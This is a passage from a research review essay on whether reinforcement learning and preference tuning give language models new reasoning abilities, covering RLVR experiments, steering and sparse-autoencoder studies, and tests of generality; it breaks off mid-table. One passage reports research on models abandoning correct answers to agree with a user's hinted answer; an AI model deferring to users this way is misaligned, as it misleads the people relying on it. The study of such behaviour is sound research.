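In all these experiments, the researchers did not fully know what was in the models' pretraining data, so a base model's rare successes might have come from memory. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this uncertainty in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training their own models on artificial problems.

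Each problem begins as a graph in which some quantities depend on others. A template then turns the graph into a story. For example, a problem might read, "A zoo has 3 lions, twice as many elephants as lions, and 4 more zebras than elephants. How many animals are there?" Solving it takes four operations, one multiplication and three additions. The same graph could also become a story about teachers in schools. The researchers can change the number of operations and the setting separately, and they know which combinations the model was trained on. They count a solution as correct only if every step matches the graph, so a lucky guess at the answer doesn't count.

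They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on ten billion tokens of problems that needed two to ten operations. They then ran RLVR on 200,000 samples, using a different range of difficulty in each experiment, and tested three groups of problems:

- Problems with two to ten operations, as in pretraining. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128.
- Problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model sometimes solved in 128 tries. Reinforcement learning on problems from this range raised pass@128.
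- Problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 here too.

The largest gain in pass@128 was 42%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that RLVR adds real ability when pretraining has left room for improvement and the training problems are at the edge of the model's competence, where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds. Otherwise, RLVR tends only to make existing solutions more frequent.

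They think this largely resolves the dispute. Yue and colleagues tested school and competition mathematics and ordinary programming, which pretraining covers heavily, so the base models could already solve most of the problems within a few hundred tries. Researchers who reported new abilities had mostly used artificial tasks that pretraining barely covers. This explanation fits the results for MATH500, where the base model's pass@256 was already 96%. It is less convincing for the competition problems that Yue and colleagues trained on. The base model failed about a third of these in 256 tries, and RLVR did not reduce that number. Those problems may have been beyond the edge of the model's competence, or 450 training steps may have been too few.

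The result for problems with 15 to 20 operations matters most for the insufficiency claim. The base model had learned every operation it needed, and a person who can do ten steps of school arithmetic can generally do fifteen. But text prediction had taught the model a method that worked only for problems about as long as those in its training data, and reinforcement learning extended that method to longer ones. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can add some generality that prediction leaves out, though the model was tiny and trained only on arithmetic stories. It isn't evidence that the model learned a new kind of reasoning, since the longer problems use the same operations.

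In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of pretraining data that came from a second setting. All the pretraining examples in that setting needed only two operations, while those in the main setting needed up to 20. When the second setting made up none or 0.1% of the data, RLVR failed to extend the longer reasoning to it. When it made up 1%, RLVR succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. A small amount of pretraining text can thus determine whether reinforcement learning works, so it is hard to say whether the resulting ability comes from pretraining or reinforcement learning.

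They also found that text prediction could produce some of this improvement. With the same total computation, models mid-trained on problems near the limit of their ability and then trained with RLVR did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than models trained with RLVR alone.

### Combining skills

One way to gain a new ability is to combine old ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using functions that change strings of letters. For example, if f reverses a string and g repeats its last letter, then f("cat") is "tac" and g(f("cat")) is "tacc". The researchers first taught a language model the individual functions, then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that combined them.

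The model learned to combine functions in pairs it had not been trained on, and it solved problems that combined more functions than any used in the reinforcement learning. The skill also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results, even though the data contained what the model needed. This direct comparison of the two kinds of training is some of the strongest evidence for the insufficiency claim's conclusion.

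In a blog post about the work, Yuan and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning on single functions made the model better at those functions but did not teach it to combine them. To learn that, it had to practise at least simple combinations. RLHF on customers' requests for stories and ideas would have provided little such practice.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result. Its problems chain together several small calculations in a finite field, a number system in which arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock. One model was trained on two-part chains during supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning then improved its performance on chains of three to five parts. Another model was trained on the individual calculations but not on chains, and reinforcement learning on the longer chains did not improve it.

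The difference may depend on whether the model ever combines skills by chance. In Qu's experiment, the only model that learned to combine two operations had already solved a handful of the training problems. Accidental successes would be much rarer when training starts with chains of three to five parts, as in *Select and Improve*, than when it starts with pairs. If this is right, Yuan and colleagues' model had a weak tendency to combine functions before reinforcement learning began. Whether strengthening such a tendency counts as adding an ability depends on the sampling budget, as it did for Qu.

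*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes an experiment in which a small model learned to rewrite strings of symbols by following simple rules, then received rewards only for correct final answers. Reinforcement learning enabled it to solve new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more samples. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions helped only at first. By Qu's standard of a feasible number of samples, the pretrained model probably lacked most of the solutions found after reinforcement learning.

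### Why some base models learn more than others

The same reinforcement learning can produce very different results in base models of similar size, which would be unexpected if the training supplied the reasoning. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B the same training on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. From 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, a player can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models began with similarly low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

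Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' solutions: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already had all four, especially checking and backtracking, and Llama showed them much less often. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions, written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that displayed these habits. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama did as well as Qwen or better.

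Solutions with wrong answers worked just as well as correct ones, provided they contained the habits. Equally long solutions filled with placeholder text did not help, and Llama stayed at 30% to 35%. The fine-tuning therefore gave Llama ways of searching that reinforcement learning could reward when they worked, rather than simply teaching it how to solve the puzzles or giving it more room to write.

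That fine-tuning used the same game, but in another experiment Gandhi and colleagues continued Llama's pretraining instead of fine-tuning it. They used mathematical web documents chosen to contain more of the four habits, and Llama then improved as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning. Both base models had learned by text prediction, and the difference between them came largely from the text. This is hard to reconcile with a general claim that prediction cannot supply what reasoning needs, but it is compatible with a narrower claim like Han and colleagues', that ordinary text leaves out too much of the reasoning.

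Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, asked how much pretraining a model needs before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can improve it. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematical, and applied RLVR to copies saved during pretraining. After only four billion tokens, RLVR raised the model's score on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. From ten billion tokens onward, RLVR alone did about as well as supervised fine-tuning followed by RLVR, even without worked solutions in post-training. Some runs on the earliest copies failed to improve, so chance still played a large part at that stage.

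When Bansal and colleagues applied RLVR directly to a base model, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. When they first fine-tuned the model on solutions, pass@32 rose, and RLVR then raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the narrowing that Yue and colleagues reported.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments also applied RLVR directly to base models. Qwen2.5's pretraining may have included so many worked solutions that it had much the same effect as fine-tuning. Alternatively, 32 tries may be too few to show the narrowing. Some base models in Yue and colleagues' tests took hundreds of tries to catch up, so Bansal and colleagues' base model might also have caught up given more tries.

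RLVR produced weaker gains on harder problems from competition mathematics. On these problems, making the model four times larger raised its scores but did not increase the gain from RLVR, while adding ten billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to pretraining increased the gain substantially. Copies with a higher pass@k before RLVR also tended to have a higher pass@k after it. The theory of coverage predicts this, since reinforcement learning needs some successes to start from.

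### How large reinforcement learning has become

OpenAI argued that InstructGPT's tuning, which used less than 2% as much computation as pretraining, was too small to teach the model much. For reasoning models in 2026, that percentage can be much higher, but it varies widely and the leading closed developers rarely publish it. Olmo 3's extended reinforcement learning run, for example, used about a tenth as much computation as training its base model, not counting the earlier post-training.

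The experiments on whether RLVR adds abilities have mostly been much smaller. Wen and colleagues repeated the training of DAPO-Qwen-32B on 32 processors for a little over two weeks, or roughly 450 processor-days. That is about a tenth of the processor-days used in the Olmo extension for a model of the same size, though the processors were of a different type. None of the experiments described here trained a model with more than 32 billion parameters. Their failure to find new abilities is therefore weak evidence about the largest runs.

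Reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the training computation for models like these, so the argument that it uses too little to add new abilities no longer applies to them. But the large share doesn't show that it has added any, because most of the computation goes into generating attempts. At one bit per reward, a run with 100 million attempts would yield at most 12.5 megabytes of information, which is tiny compared with the pretraining text. Still, AlphaZero developed great skill from similarly sparse feedback.

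More computation lets a model learn from rarer successes. Yue and colleagues' run made about 230 attempts per problem. A run that made 100 million attempts at 100,000 problems would make 1,000 per problem, enough for a 63% chance of at least one success on a problem the model solves once in a thousand tries. As the model improves, it sometimes solves problems that used to be out of reach, and it can then learn from those successes. Over a long run, this could take a model well past what its base version would produce in a practical number of samples, provided there are enough problems at each level of difficulty.

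## What tuning changes inside the model

A model may score higher after tuning because tuning changed how it uses mechanisms built during pretraining, or because tuning built new ones. Scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so researchers have examined what happens inside the network and altered it to observe the effects.

### Activations, steering and sparse autoencoders

As a model processes a token, each layer adds to the values in a list of a thousand or more numbers, called activations. The activations depend on the text, unlike the parameters, which stay the same once training ends. Attention heads add information from earlier tokens. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector, multiplied by how strongly the current activations trigger it.

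The list can be thought of as a point in space, which moves when something adds a vector to it. Steering means adding a chosen vector v to the activations h while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the vector's strength. If a vector makes a model start checking its work, the model probably has some mechanism for checking, which the vector triggers.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and represents any set of activations as the sum of a few of them. One feature might be active at paragraph breaks and another at plus signs. A feature can be active during a calculation without contributing to it, so researchers also add or remove features and check whether the model's answers change.

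Tuning normally doesn't change the number of attention heads or neurons in a model, so "new machinery" means a new arrangement of existing parts. The difference between redirecting existing machinery and building new machinery is therefore a matter of degree.

### Toxic text after preference tuning

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how direct preference optimisation (DPO) changes GPT2-medium, an early OpenAI model with 355 million parameters. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's activations, which gave them a "toxic" direction. They then found neurons whose vectors pointed in a similar direction and promoted swear words and insults. They trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of Wikipedia sentences. A program generated the pairs, so nobody had to rank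 them.

On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, DPO lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic neurons had barely changed, but tiny changes in many other neurons had moved the activations away from the region that triggers them. When Lee and colleagues made seven of the toxic neurons respond more strongly, the score went back up to 0.458.

This explanation turned out to be incomplete. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) set only the toxic neurons in four untuned models to their post-DPO activity. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT2-medium and as little as 2.5% in the other models. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. About half of the neurons moved the activations away from toxicity and half towards it, with a slight net effect towards less toxic text. But DPO had hardly changed the weights in any of the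 four models, so Lee and colleagues still seem to be right that it leaves the mechanism for producing toxic text in place.

These results show that tuning can suppress a behaviour without removing the ability behind it. They may not carry over to reasoning, because avoiding a behaviour is easier than producing one. A model can avoid an insult by writing almost anything else, while a proof needs every step to be right. DPO could also add new mechanisms while leaving the old ones in place, and an experiment on toxicity would not detect that. Small changes in the weights do not show that a model learned little, since tiny changes cut toxicity by more than half here.

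Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied a behavior closer to reasoning. A model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly often switches to a wrong answer if the user adds "I think the answer is B." Most of the base models they tested already did this when the question was in plain text, although a common explanation is that preference tuning teaches the habit because people like to be agreed with. In three models, undoing the hint's effect on just eight attention heads reversed 69% to 92% of the switches.

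In chat format, the base models seemed resistant to hints only because most rarely got the question right to begin with. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing hints. In chat format, the tuned model then followed hints at least as often as one fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. Tuning had made an existing behavior appear in a new format, as the elicitation view predicts. Later training also had an influence of its own, with a final stage of RLVR increasing the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons with the DPO versions.

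### Steering with a reasoning model's timing

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to reproduce a reasoning model's advantage using abilities the base model already had:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on sentences from a reasoning model's solutions, which sorted the sentences into 5 to 15 categories of reasoning step.
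2. For each category, they trained a vector that pushed the base model towards the token the reasoning model would have written at such a step.
3. They had the base model solve new problems while the reasoning model read along. Where the two models preferred the same next token, the base model continued unaided. Where they disagreed, the autoencoder picked a category from the reasoning model's activations, and the matching vector steered the base model.

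These are some of the results on MATH500:

| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Steered base model | Reasoning model's score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| ORZ-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
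| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

On three mathematics tests, steering recovered an average of about 76% of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning, and it affected only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. For the models whose training included imitation, the average recovery was about 11%. The choice of vector mattered. In the two models that Venhoff and colleagues checked, picking the category at random cut the recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and random directions made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

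They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while imitation also teaches it new kinds. The 76% figure overstates the case because it includes very small models and easy school problems. For the two largest models on the two harder tests, steering recovered between 49% and 60%.

The steered model also had a lot of help from the reasoning model, which read every token and chose where to steer and with which vector. Those choices could carry enough information to give away the answers, though Venhoff and colleagues argue that a handful of vectors cannot hold that much. If steering affects 50 tokens of a solution and there are 15 vectors to choose from, the choices could carry nearly 200 bits, and a three-digit answer needs only ten. The steering probably doesn't spell out answers, but it could easily signal that the last step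 was wrong, and noticing mistakes is a large part of solving a problem.

This result, like Yue and colleagues' results for distillation, is roughly the opposite of what we would expect if the insufficiency claim were true. But Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may not have captured what imitation changed.

### What imitation adds

Other studies also suggest that imitation changes more inside a model than reinforcement learning does. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) compared which attention heads were important before and after training. Fine-tuning on worked solutions brought many additional heads into use, and most of them stayed in use. Reinforcement learning brought in fewer and often dropped them again as the reward rose and fell.

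It is less clear that the additional heads do the reasoning. When Park and colleagues switched some of them off in a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, its score on AIME 2025 fell from 26.6% to 16.6%, or three problems out of 30. But in the 7-billion-parameter version, the score on AIME 2024 rose from 40.0% to 53.3%. Park and colleagues also identified each model's heads using text in that model's own style, so some heads may help it write phrases like "Okay, so I have this problem" rather than solve problems. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the layers most important for mathematics stayed largely the same throughout post-training.

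*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a case between redirecting an existing ability and building one from scratch. It reports a direction in the activations of the base model Llama-3.1-8B that caused backtracking when added to the distilled version of the model, but not when added to the base model itself. Pretraining had apparently produced part of what backtracking requires, and imitation had connected this internal signal to the new behaviour.

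### Vectors that stay the same at every token

A simpler kind of steering needs no second model. Researchers freeze the network, give each layer one vector to add at every token, and train only the vectors with reinforcement learning. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that such vectors matched full reinforcement learning on standard mathematics tests.

This is better evidence for the elicitation view than Venhoff and colleagues' experiment. A fixed vector does not specify when to check a result or start again, so any improvement in the model's timing must come from the rest of the network, which training did not change.

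The vectors can also raise scores largely by changing the first word of a solution. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) trained one vector at a time to see what each layer contributed. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector in the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the base model and the fully trained one. Its main effect was to make solutions begin with the word "To". Putting "To" at the start of the base model's answer, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. In an instruction-tuned Llama model, the favoured opening was "Step", and the last-layer vector closed much less of the gap.

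A vector in the second-to-last layer of the Qwen model raised accuracy further. It also made "To" more likely, and it made words such as "calculations" more likely relative to "solution", which may keep the model from finishing too early.

### A few decisions on hard problems

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang and colleagues tested several explanations of this kind on 120 AIME problems. As in their experiment with borrowed tokens, they changed what Qwen3-4B-Base wrote and measured how much of the gain from RLVR each change recovered.

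| Change to the base model | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| Begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Begin with "Alright", then use the base model's own top choice wherever the two models disagree | 14.7% |
| Use the trained model's top choice wherever the two models disagree | 18.4% |
| Insert "Wait" after certain formulas | 4.5% |
| Insert "Wait" whenever it is among the five likeliest tokens | 6.3% |
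| RLVR instead of any change | 19.3% |

Most of the simple explanations failed. Power sampling, raising the probability of first-person pronouns, and choosing the first 100 tokens more cautiously all brought no real gain. The opening word helped, but most of the gain came from later choices. Using the base model's own top choice achieved much less than borrowing a token at the same places, so avoiding a random pick could explain only part of the benefit.

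It also did not help to insert "Wait" as often as the trained model does. When Zhang and colleagues inserted it six or more times, all 282 resulting responses were wrong. In one successful solution, by contrast, the trained model wrote "Wait" just after reaching a total of 809, which led it to check for double counting.

These results only partly fit Venhoff and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning teaches a model "when" to use a few kinds of step. Zhang and colleagues found that the base model's own confidence is already a good indicator of where training changes its predictions most, but that choosing the right token there was harder. Many of the borrowed tokens also changed only ordinary wording, which is difficult to describe as a matter of timing.

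The few borrowed tokens also nearly doubled the average length of a response, from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, because each one changed what the base model wrote next. With 256 tries per problem, the base model solved 67.5% of the problems with borrowed tokens and 61.6% without them, while the trained model solved 61.4%. The improvement over the base model alone could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues caution that these results don't show whether RLVR created reasoning that the base model could never have produced, since both models wrote part of each solution.

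### Formatting features and arithmetic features

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* uses one sparse autoencoder to track Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through reinforcement learning, because separate autoencoders would have learned different sets of features. The autoencoder was trained on activations from 13 versions of the model, saved before and during reinforcement learning. The features that grew stronger were mostly active at arithmetic signs, the edges of formulas and paragraph breaks. Features for the people, objects and units in a problem grew weaker. The changes were small and mostly close to the output.

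They then steered the starting model with the strengthened features and report recovering around 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning. The gain was mostly in formatting. When an answer had to be correct and in the required format, steering raised the score from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. When the format did not matter, the starting model already scored 27.5%, compared with 33.3% for the steered model and 30.8% for the trained model, and differences that small could be chance.

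Formatting explains only part of the improvement. The longer training run also added about 11 points that did not depend on format, although a related base model could already solve, within 64 tries, every problem that reinforcement learning fixed. About 86% of the increase in feature strength happened in the first 50 steps, so the later improvement must have come largely from something other than stronger features.

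Tuning may act partly through a small set of features connected with arithmetic. Removing these features from the trained model lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than one point. Removing the arithmetic features had almost no effect on logic puzzles, so they are not a general reasoning mechanism. Adding them to the starting model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points gained through reinforcement learning. The features stayed active throughout a solution in the trained model but faded in the starting model.

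The failure to inject the features is some evidence that reinforcement learning changed more than a single direction. It may have built a way of keeping the calculation going, or strengthened an existing one that was too weak to last. Results from adding worked examples to the prompt suggest that which of these it did depends on the difficulty of the problems. The examples raised a base model's score on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, nearly the 76.0% it reached after reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0% to only 45.2%, compared with 61.4% after reinforcement learning.

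The autoencoder's features also left about half of the variation in the activations unexplained, and that half could contain an important change. Removing features gave clear results at 1.5 billion parameters but inconclusive ones at 3 and 7 billion. The main model had already been through instruction tuning, so some of what it already had may have come from that tuning rather than from pretraining.

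### Recovering a score and finding its source

None of the models in these experiments on reasoning had more than 32 billion parameters, and most had 8 billion or fewer. Nearly all of the tests were in mathematics, but *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) studied models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters that learned to play noughts and crosses. Reinforcement learning changed which features were most prominent in these models, without adding or removing information about the game's concepts. The measurements came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so they would have missed any mechanisms that form during reasoning.

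Even if a vector made a base model reason as well as the tuned model, the origin of the ability would remain uncertain. The base model can evidently work that way, but reinforcement learning may have reached the same score through a different mechanism. Training the vector could also have taught the model something, so a useful control would be to train the same vectors in a copy saved early in pretraining.

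Researchers also usually cannot tell whether a behaviour was absent from a base model, rare in it, or already present in its training data. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) avoids this problem by training a model from scratch, but only on an artificial task.

The largest gap in the argument about RLHF is that the preference-tuning experiments covered toxicity and hints, while the reasoning experiments covered RLVR and imitation. Nemotron-Cascade would be a good model for connecting the two, because its mathematics and code scores rose after RLHF. If steering the pre-RLHF version towards shorter, less repetitive answers produced the same gain, RLHF would probably not have added any reasoning.

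## Whether the reasoning in base models is general

A prompt can bring out an ability that works only on a narrow range of problems. A child who knows the times tables can answer 7 × 8 at once but may not know how to multiply 13 by 17. Prompting and light tuning get base models to solve many familiar problems, but this does not show how far the ability extends. If it does not extend far, text prediction may not have produced general reasoning, even if preference tuning adds little.

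### Three tests of generality

Suppose a model can work out how many pencils a shop has if it starts with 27 and receives 35 more. Three kinds of change would test how general that skill is:

- Change the surface details. The shop has 46 candles and receives 38 more.
- Change the rules. The shop writes its numbers in base 9, so the answer is 63 instead of 62.
- Combine known steps in a new way. The shop packs all its pencils into boxes of 12, and the model has to say how many are left over.

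A model that had only memorised the answer would fail all three. A model that had learned addition only in base 10 would get the candle question right but not the base 9 one. People also make more mistakes in base 9, so the size of a drop in accuracy matters more than whether one occurs.

### New names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They tested 25 models, some base and some tuned, and put eight worked examples in every prompt, which made the test reasonably fair to the base models. Most models did worse on the new versions. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct fell from 88.0% to 82.1%, although GPT-4o hardly changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were reproducing steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

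That conclusion now looks too strong. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, and after accounting for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. Another model, Phi-2, no longer did worse on the new versions when it wrote a short program and left the arithmetic to a computer. Trouble with large numbers is a real weakness, but it is different from being unable to work out how to solve the problem.

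Newer models are much less affected by changes to a problem. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) makes seven kinds of change, at increasing strength, to the same 100 problems. Stronger models handled most rewording and reformatting, and only GPT-4o-mini collapsed when the problems contained distracting material. But *GSM-SEM* (2026) reports that accuracy falls further as a problem's meaning moves away from the original, even when the calculation stays the same.

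*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 tuned models on 136 groups of easy questions, each with an original and three variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four versions correctly four times each, GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.0%. Most errors came from misreading images.

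Among the 12 best models, failing one version of a question only weakly predicted failing the others, which suggests occasional lapses more than missing abilities. But about 8% of the wrong answers looked like recitation, because the model solved a well-known puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of noticing the changed detail. These answers made up less than 1% of all attempts, and Kelly and colleagues had selected the questions because earlier models got them wrong.

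### Changed rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 on eleven tasks, both in their usual form and with altered rules. For instance, the models had to add in base 9 or judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. The researchers checked whether the models understood each new rule by asking an easier question, such as which number follows 18 in base 9 (20). On most tasks the models did better than chance under the altered rules, but they did consistently worse than under the usual ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures tied to familiar conditions.

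McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested GPT-4 on shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common on the web. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. The same method works for all of these shifts, so GPT-4 had not learned it in a general form.

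GPT-4 also did better when the answer was a likely piece of text. With a shift of 13, it decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of improbable strings of words. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. Suppose the letters favour a strange but correct message by 100 to 1 over a familiar one, and the familiar message is 1,000 times as common in text. A model that combines these odds will favour the wrong message by 10 to 1.

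Training a model to reason reduced these problems but did not remove them. OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that o1 correctly formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for first letters. But its accuracy on shift ciphers fell from 92% on the most probable messages to 47% on the least probable. It was also worse at sorting words into reverse alphabetical order than into alphabetical order when every word began with the same letter.

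Altered facts can cause similar trouble. Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, asked models 214 questions about a football database, then asked matching questions about a copy with altered facts, such as a player's citizenship. GPT-5.4-Mini answered every simple lookup correctly in both versions. On questions that required combining tables and comparing dates, its accuracy fell from 77.0% to 58.1%, while Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's fell only from 94.6% to 89.2%. Both are small tuned models, so larger ones might do better.

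### Unfamiliar programming languages

Han and colleagues tested whether models could carry simple programming skills into languages that seldom appear in training data. One was Brainfuck, which has eight commands for moving between memory cells and changing the numbers in them. The prompts explained the whole language and included worked examples. With ten examples, GPT-4o printed the required two-letter word 13% of the time and o1 65%. In another task, o1 copied strings of five characters 95% of the time, while GPT-4o always failed. Neither could reliably sort a list of five items.

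In Befunge, a language whose instructions are laid out on a two-dimensional grid, GPT-4o printed every word correctly after ten examples, and o1 printed 93% correctly. Both models scored zero on programs for factorials and Fibonacci numbers. Both had been tuned, and Han and colleagues think o1's lead in another language, Brainfuck, probably came from its reinforcement learning.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), a larger successor, found the same weakness in early 2026 models. It tested five tuned models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 80 problems in five such languages. The strongest models solved all 80 in Python, but the best result in the unfamiliar languages was 11.2%, which GPT-5.4 achieved in Befunge by running its programs and correcting them up to five times. No model solved any problem above the easiest of four levels. Adding three worked examples raised scores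 by an average of only 0.8 percentage points.

The gap between 100% and 11.2% overstates how narrow the models' reasoning is. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that the languages are hard by design, and a good Python programmer would also struggle to sort a list in Brainfuck. A better comparison would use an invented language as convenient as Python, or test people who had just read the same instructions. These results also predate GPT-6.2 and the other models Kelly and colleagues tested.

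### Longer combinations of known steps

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made problems longer by adding clauses. In one, the model must calculate the price of a 60-minute phone call when the rate drops after 10 minutes. A harder version adds a second drop after 25 minutes, and the hardest also adds a discount if the bill exceeds $10. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct scored 82.1% on the basic versions, 64.8% with one added clause and 44.8% with two.

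Some decline is expected, since each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. If a basic problem takes four steps and the model solves 82.1% of them, it gets each step right about 95% of the time. Two more steps at that rate would lower its score to about 74%. The actual score of 44.8% is much lower, although a conditional discount is probably harder than an ordinary step.

Fine-tuning Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one added clause made it slightly better at such problems but worse at problems with two added clauses. This is some evidence that imitating solutions of one length does not teach a model to write longer ones. It is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' results on artificial arithmetic stories, where reinforcement learning extended a method to longer problems after pretraining had taught it only for short ones.

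More capable reasoning models did much better. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 92.7% on the basic versions and 94.0% on those with two added clauses. Its score fell to 77.4%, and GPT-4o's to 63.1%, when Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant details, such as five of the kiwis in a problem being smaller than average. Models still struggled with very long combinations in early 2026. Sharma and Chopra cite a test of recognising convex functions in which leading models' scores fell from about 1.0 to 0.2 as the number of nested functions rose from 2 to 100.

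### Failures that survive preference tuning

GPT-4's trouble with an unusual cipher is good evidence that its reasoning was narrow. But GPT-4 had already been through RLHF when it had this trouble, and when it had trouble with long numbers, so RLHF had not given it the general method. The same applies to most of the other failures here, because nearly all the models had already been tuned.

The base version of GPT-4 probably lacked the general method too, since RLHF is unlikely to have removed it. The failure is therefore some evidence that text prediction does not produce general reasoning, but the need for human feedback adds nothing to that evidence.

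A base model's failure can show that tuning supplied something missing only if tuning repairs the failure and the base model was given a suitable prompt. Wu and colleagues left out open models because those models followed instructions too poorly for their answers to be scored. This was sensible for their purposes, but it meant they could not compare a model before and after tuning.

### The same test on base and tuned models

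Mirzadeh and colleagues tested several base models alongside their tuned versions. Some of the Gemma and Llama pairs have identical scores in several columns, which may be a copying error, so the two Mistral pairs are the most useful. All four Mistral models have seven billion parameters.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | One added clause | Two added clauses | Irrelevant detail |
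|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral v0.1, base | 48.0% | 41.1% | 17.4% | 5.5% | 16.2% |
| Mistral v0.1, tuned | 42.0% | 30.5% | 13.1% | 4.0% | 10.1% |
| Mistral v0.3, base | 44.0% | 40.0% | 15.6% | 3.9% | 16.7% |
| Mistral v0.3, tuned | 56.0% | 50.0% | 24.5% | 10.8% | 15.9% |

Tuning lowered every score for v0.1. For v0.3, it raised every score except the one on problems with irrelevant details. If tuning had made the reasoning more general, the tuned model should have kept more of its original accuracy when the problems changed. With new names and numbers, the base version of v0.3 kept 91% of its accuracy and the tuned version kept 89%. With two added clauses, the base version kept 9% and the tuned version kept 19%. This is a small sign of improvement on longer problems, but v0.1 did not show the same gain.

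The results from Długosz and colleagues are mixed too. Their models include seven pairs of base and tuned versions. New names and numbers significantly affected only the base version in three pairs, only the tuned version in two, and neither version in two. A significant result for one model and not the other does not prove that they differ, but there is no sign that tuning consistently made models less sensitive to these changes.

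Wang and Liu's comparison seems to favour tuning much more strongly:

| Model | Real facts | Altered facts |
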